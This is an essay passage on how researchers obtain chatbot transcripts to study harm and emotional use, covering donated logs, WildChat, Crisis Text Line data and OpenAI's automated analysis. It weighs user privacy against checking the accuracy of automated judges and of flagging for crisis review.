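Researchers outside the companies have found a few ways to get transcripts, and each affects what they can learn. Moore and colleagues asked people to donate their logs, removed identifying details, and won't release the logs in full. The 19 participants had agreed to take part, or their families had shared the logs. Researchers can't estimate how often harm occurs from people who volunteer because a chatbot harmed them. Public collections such as WildChat are easy to obtain, but people who know that strangers may read their chats might leave out their worst troubles.

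Gong and colleagues worked with Crisis Text Line itself, which removed identifying details before they saw any data. They signed an agreement on how they could use the data and paraphrased the messages they published. They also kept the data off outside companies' systems, so they couldn't use the strongest commercial models as judges. That restriction is reasonable for a crisis line, especially as a story can identify someone even without a name.

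AI companies have by far the most data. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) used automated analysis to study emotional use of the assistant. According to MIT Media Lab's *OpenAI MIT research collaboration affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT*, OpenAI analysed nearly 40 million interactions this way, without human involvement, to protect users' privacy. However, this means nobody can complete the last step of the audit by reading the flagged conversations to check whether the judge was right. A company could protect privacy and still check the judge by running it on every conversation and asking a small random group of users whether trained people may read theirs. It should report how many refuse, because they may differ from those who agree.

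Moore and colleagues recommend that companies share anonymised records of harm, including borderline cases, with independent researchers through secure repositories. These records would help people study how conversations go wrong, but an audit would also need a random sample of ordinary conversations, since records of harm can't show how many conversations went well.

They also suggest that crisis workers could review flagged chats and join the conversation. This might save someone whom a hotline number hasn't helped. But 51 of the 133 violence flags in their study were wrong, so at that rate strangers would often enter private conversations in which nobody had threatened anyone. A service that plans to do this should tell users before they start typing.
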